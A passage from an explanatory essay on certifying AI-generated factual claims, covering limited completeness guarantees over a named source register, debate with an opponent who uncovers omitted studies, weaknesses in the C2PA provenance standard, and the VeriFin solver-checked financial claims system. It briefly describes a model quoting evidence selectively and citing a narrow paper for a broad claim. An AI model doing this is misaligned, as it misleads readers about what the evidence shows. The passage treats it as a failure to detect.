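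Kekatos and colleagues suggest a more limited guarantee. The system would name a collection of sources, such as a register of medical trials, and promise that it had considered every relevant document there up to a given date. A single overlooked document would prove the promise broken. The guarantee would not cover evidence outside the collection, and Kekatos and colleagues think that covering the whole web is the wrong goal.

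An opponent could also help, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debates, but would first have to find some of the nineteen missing studies. Producing a few of them would be enough to expose the selective quotation, and the judge could check them quickly.

### Factual claims that come close

Some claims are about a document itself. To check the claim "The railway's annual report gives a figure of 8 per cent for 2025", a reader needs only a genuine copy of the report and enough surrounding text to show what the figure means. A digital signature can help establish where a file came from, but it does not show that the contents are true. Kekatos and colleagues also cite research that found weaknesses in C2PA, the main standard for recording the origin of media files. Programs that follow the standard can disagree about a file's trusted timestamp, which an attacker could exploit to cast doubt on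 a genuine file.

A citation can also come close to being a checkable certificate when the claim is that something exists. One paper is enough to show that at least one published trial reported a benefit from a treatment, whatever other trials found. The claim that the treatment works is much broader, though a model might cite the same paper for it.

Calculations from an agreed record are another good case. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a system that uses a logic solver to check financial claims against data that companies have filed. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. This is good evidence of soundness on those claims, but not of completeness.

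The timetable answer contains one claim of this kind. Anyone who accepts the railway's figures can confirm the fall from 10 to 8 per cent with one subtraction and one division. To show that the timetable caused the fall, the answer would need further evidence, perhaps from similar lines that kept their old timetables, and the reader would have to judge whether the comparison was fair.
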